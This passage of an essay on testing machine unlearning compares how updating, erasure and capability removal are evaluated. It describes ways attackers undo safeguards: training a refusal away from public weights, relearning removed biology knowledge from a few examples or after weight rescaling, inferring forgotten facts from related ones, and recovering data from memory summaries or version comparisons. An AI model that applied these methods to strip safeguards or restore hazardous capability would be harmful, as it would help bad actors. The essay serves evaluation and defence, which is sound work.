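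### Capability removal: the best attacker within a budget

For the pathogen, the tester begins with the threat model. A student might have an account on the hosted service and 10,000 queries. A funded group might have the weights, a million dollars and six months of two virologists' time. Several teams then attack independently, and the result that counts is the best one:

G(b) = max over attackers a of s(a, b) − s₀(b)

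Here s(a, b) is the score attacker a achieves using the model with budget b, and s₀(b) is the best score anyone can achieve with the same budget without the model. The model passes if G(b) stays below a dangerous level for every b up to the declared budget. Plotting the scores against b gives the cost curve that the filtering experiments showed was needed.

The maximum matters because one success is enough. If four teams complete 5% of the task and a fifth completes 80%, the average is only 20%. The same reasoning applies to how questions are worded. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) scores each fact by the worst case over paraphrases and different contexts, and finds that testing only one wording can substantially overstate how much knowledge was removed.

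Tests that plot recovered capability against the amount of retraining should start with very small amounts. Feng and colleagues report an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which RMU lowered a model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, and training on just five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%. A test that began at a thousand examples would not have shown how few the attack needed. In Feng and colleagues' own experiments, relearning also tended to need fewer examples when they matched the format of the removal data, so testers should try several formats. They should also try rescaling the weights before training, which sped up the relearning of a filtered model in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*.

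*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reduces such a curve to one number, the amount of computing an attack needs to reach a chosen success rate. The rate is adjustable and defaults to 50%. That default may be suitable for attacks that elicit rude replies, but it is far too high for attacks that elicit help with a pathogen.

Unlike in the erasure test, a capability counts here even if the attack supplied the knowledge behind it. If a group can buy the missing textbooks within its budget and train the model on them, the resulting capability is real. The group could also train someone else's model on them, and s₀ accounts for that. The test answers must stay out of the training material, since a real attacker wouldn't have them.

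A pass means only that these teams, with this budget, failed.

### Four models and three tests

The next table applies the tests to four models. For three of them, the developer applies refusal, replacement or retraining to the request at the top of each column. The fourth, trained without the hazardous field, is the same in every column. Its training data left out every text on dangerous pathogens but included the old council minutes and the employee's email.

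| Model | Updating | Erasure | Capability removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Fail | Fail | Fail if the weights are public; possible pass if hosted |
| Gives a replacement answer | Pass if related answers agree | Fail | Fail |
| Retrained without the named records | Fail | Pass | Usually fail |
| Trained without the hazardous field | Fail | Fail | Pass up to a stated budget |

The refusing model fails the update test because it doesn't give users Adair's name. It fails the erasure test because the retrained reference model would give the employee's job title, while the refusing model does not. If its weights are public, it also fails the capability removal test, because an attacker can train the refusal away. On a hosted service, it could pass that test if the best attacking team, with a customer's access, still got nothing useful.

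An update calls for a replacement answer. The model passes if it also gets the consequences, the history and the unrelated facts right, which few edits have managed so far. Giving the employee a different job title fails as erasure, because the reference model would have no reason to state the false title and her records still influence the weights. For the pathogen, replacing the answer would mean teaching the model a wrong procedure. An attacker could ask about the steps separately or use a textbook to spot the error. An edit that doesn't spread to related facts is a nuisance in an update, but here it could let an attacker recover the correct procedure.

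Retraining without the documents that call Keller mayor teaches the model nothing about Adair, so the update fails. Retraining without the employee's records passes the erasure test by definition, if the auditor's search found them all. Retraining without a few named virology papers usually fails the capability removal test, because other papers and textbooks teach much of the same biology. It could pass only if the dangerous knowledge came from those papers alone.

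The model trained without the hazardous field still names Keller, because Keller's election is unrelated to pathogens. The employee's email also still influences it. It would pass the erasure test only if someone had asked to erase exactly the documents that were excluded from training. It can pass the capability removal test, but only against attackers whose budget is too small to teach it the missing biology or supply it in the prompt.

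A developer could pass all three tests by combining the treatments. But a pass in one column is no evidence about the other two, and a different model passes most clearly in each column.

### When a model can infer what it forgot

A model may stop outputting a fact and still hold enough related facts to reconstruct it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters.

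Wei and colleagues chose 200 facts that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had each learned, and applied five removal methods. They then asked the treated models about related facts, following chains of up to three links through a public knowledge base, and kept the links that a model affirmed with enough confidence. A separate language model, o4-mini, was given only these links and rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they supported the fact meant to be removed. The effectiveness score is the average relative fall in this rating, so a fall from 5 to 2 counts as 0.6.

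In most settings, effectiveness was at least 20% lower by this measure than when the judge considered only the fact itself, and in more than half it was over 30% lower. One treated model's answers had become uncertain about whether the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but they still linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties, and that company to the building. These links make the original fact likely but don't prove it, since a firm known for its work with a company may not have designed every building the company owns.

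After an update, the model should be able to infer the new fact from related facts. If it knows that Adair signs Norwick's mayoral orders and that only the mayor signs them, it should conclude that Adair is the mayor. If it still concludes from the related facts that Keller is the mayor, the update has failed.

For erasure, the model may still make the inference when the remaining data support it. Suppose the forget set was a named document about B+H Architects, and ordinary company pages about the other two links stayed in the training data. A reference model retrained without the document would still learn those links and could make the same inference. Wei and colleagues had no retrained reference, so we can't tell from their scores how much of the surviving support would also remain after a correct erasure.

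Removing a dangerous capability fails if an attacker can still infer a missing step from general biology, even if every fact in the chain is harmless. The developer may then have to disrupt the supporting facts too, which would make the model somewhat less useful to legitimate users. Wei and colleagues found that when a method kept more than 80% of a model's answers to nearby questions unchanged, the supporting links mostly survived too. In one exception, NPO applied to Llama through a small set of added weights reached an effectiveness of 0.585 while leaving about 94% of nearby answers unchanged, so a developer may sometimes be able to avoid the trade-off.

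The judge stands in for an attacker, and a stronger judge might find links that o4-mini missed. The three researchers who rated 50 of the cases by hand agreed closely with o4-mini overall, but they missed some paths in the largest sets of facts, and o4-mini missed some that needed several steps. A capability test should therefore use the strongest judge available and repeat the rating as models improve.

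### Retrieval, memory and tools

Many assistants search documents, remember earlier conversations and use tools, so old information can come back from these sources even if a developer changes the weights perfectly. Xu and colleagues organise the evidence about such systems into six dimensions, which the examples in the table apply to the three requests.

| Dimension | What the tester checks | Example |
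|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | How much influence the target still has | The assistant no longer addresses letters to Mayor Keller |
| Specificity | Whether other information survives | It still knows when Keller's term began |
| Utility | Whether permitted tasks still work | It can still draft letters to the council |
| Robustness | Whether someone can recover the target | An attacker tries another tool to obtain the missing biology |
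| Persistence | Whether the result lasts after later changes | Keller's name stays out of current answers after the developer rebuilds the search index |
| Completeness | Whether the tests cover every relevant place and path | The employee's address is also gone from summaries, caches and backups |

Under their pass rule, a system must meet the declared limits on every path, for every kind of access and every time it is tested. If a test is missing, the claim is unsupported. A developer cannot turn a fail into a pass by declaring the failed component out of scope.

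One experiment shows why erasure needs to be complete. Researchers planted made-up secrets in 50 conversation histories of an assistant built on Gemma 3 12B. When they deleted only the raw records, the worst leakage rate was still 0.20, because the assistant had also stored summaries. Rewriting the summaries reduced it to 0.11, and deleting everything derived from the secrets reduced it to zero. Erasing the employee's data would have to include any summary of her messages.

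In another experiment, a system for medical questions deleted 100 items from both its memory and its weights. Searches of the memory then found none of the items, but the model still answered 73% of the questions about them correctly. Other medical texts may support the same answers, so we can't tell whether the erasure worked without knowing how a model that never learned the items would score. If the items had been steps for making a pathogen, the 73% would count against the system wherever the knowledge came from.

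Removing the ability to use a tool is also a narrow aim. ToolDelete, a method for doing this, lowered a model's performance with the tools it was meant to lose from 75.7 to 28.7 and barely changed its performance with the others. The test didn't cover files or messages the model had already produced with those tools.

For updating, the tester runs all four groups of questions through the whole assistant, then repeats them after maintenance. For erasure, the reference must also be a whole system. Xu and colleagues suggest replaying the system's history without the target event, which is feasible for stored conversations but harder if the event changed what users did next. Both versions must also go through any later compression or fine-tuning before the tester compares them. For capability removal, the attackers keep the search tool switched on, and the baseline attacker gets an ordinary search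 engine.

### Requests that don't fit one category

Some requests need more than one test. Suppose the employee is a witness in hiding and her file contains her new address. The address is private, and it is dangerous because someone may want to find her. A model retrained without her file can pass the erasure test and still give her address if a delivery company's leaked customer list remains in the training data. The developer should therefore also run the capability test, which in this case measures whether someone looking for her gets further with the model than without it. The developer should treat the address as safe only if the model passes both tests.

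The definition of erasure does not include an attacker, but a motivated snooper, such as a former partner who has the weights, might try measurements that the tester never thought of. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes a practical form of certification that compares the two models on the measurements an adversary might use. This makes the threat model explicit, but only a guarantee such as certified removal covers every possible measurement.

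The snooper may also have downloaded the old model. Xu and colleagues cite work showing that comparing the versions before and after removal can reveal what the developer removed. Better erasure doesn't solve this, because even a model perfectly retrained without the employee's records differs from the old one in exactly the ways those records caused. The new model would correctly pass the erasure test, even though its release helped the snooper. If the employee's concern is what a determined person can learn about her, she needs a test of exposure that specifies the attacker. The EDPB's question about the means someone is reasonably likely to use is closer to that than the researchers' definition of erasure.

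The hardest combination is correcting a libel while also erasing it. Dorian, the invented man whom a model links to fraud, wants the developer to remove the influence of the false forum posts. He also wants the model's answers about the allegations to identify them as false. The reference model was retrained without the posts, so it may have no information about the allegations. A model that gives the answer Dorian wants would differ from the reference and fail a naive comparison.

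The tests can still work in sequence. The developer erases the posts and compares the result with the reference. It then teaches both models the correction and compares them again, so that the correction doesn't count as a difference. Finally, the tester runs the updating questions, including the history group, which checks that the model never describes Dorian as a former fraudster. This follows the order of the Levi identity, in which an agent gives up the old belief before adding the new one. Dorian may prefer to skip the correction, because denying the accusation also tells people about it.

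For Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who has no known false records to erase, only the updating test applies.

These cases suggest that the three categories work better as a list of conditions to check than as a way to sort requests. One request may have to meet two of the conditions, and a privacy request may need to be tested against the kind of attacker used in the capability test.

### What the tests cost and who could run them

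The city council could run the updating test itself. It would write a few hundred questions about Norwick and put them to a hosted model, which would answer them in minutes. Mazhar and Galhotra (2026), in *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning*, argue that practical tests must work with a limited number of queries and without access to the weights. The updating test can meet both conditions. Most of the work is deciding which answers should change, and public databases can supply part of the list.

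Erasure is the hardest aim for an outsider to test alone. An outsider can query the model and find information that should have been erased, but only the developer has the data needed to train a reference model without that information. Training three reference models for a leading model would cost about three times as much as training the original. Developers could reduce the cost by using the same reference models for many people's erasure requests. An auditor should choose the test questions, and how far the model's results may differ from the reference models', before seeing any results.

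Tests of capability removal need many attacks, including resource-intensive ones. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) measured how safeguards against malicious fine-tuning erode. One experiment used 96 training runs of 3,375 steps each. The researchers saved 2,016 versions of the models during these runs and tested each on 1,000 harmful prompts and 600 general capability questions, more than 3.2 million items in all. These figures exclude the work of building the defences. All 96 runs used the same file of attack data, but a serious test of pathogen-related capabilities would need varied data and people with laboratory expertise.

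Few organisations could do this safely. A government institute or a specialised evaluation group could run the attacks under secure access. The developer could pay for the computing but would not choose the teams. The questions and the most effective attacks would have to stay secret. The budget, the baseline and the threshold for a dangerous gain could mostly be public, which would avoid the problem METR raised about gpt-oss.
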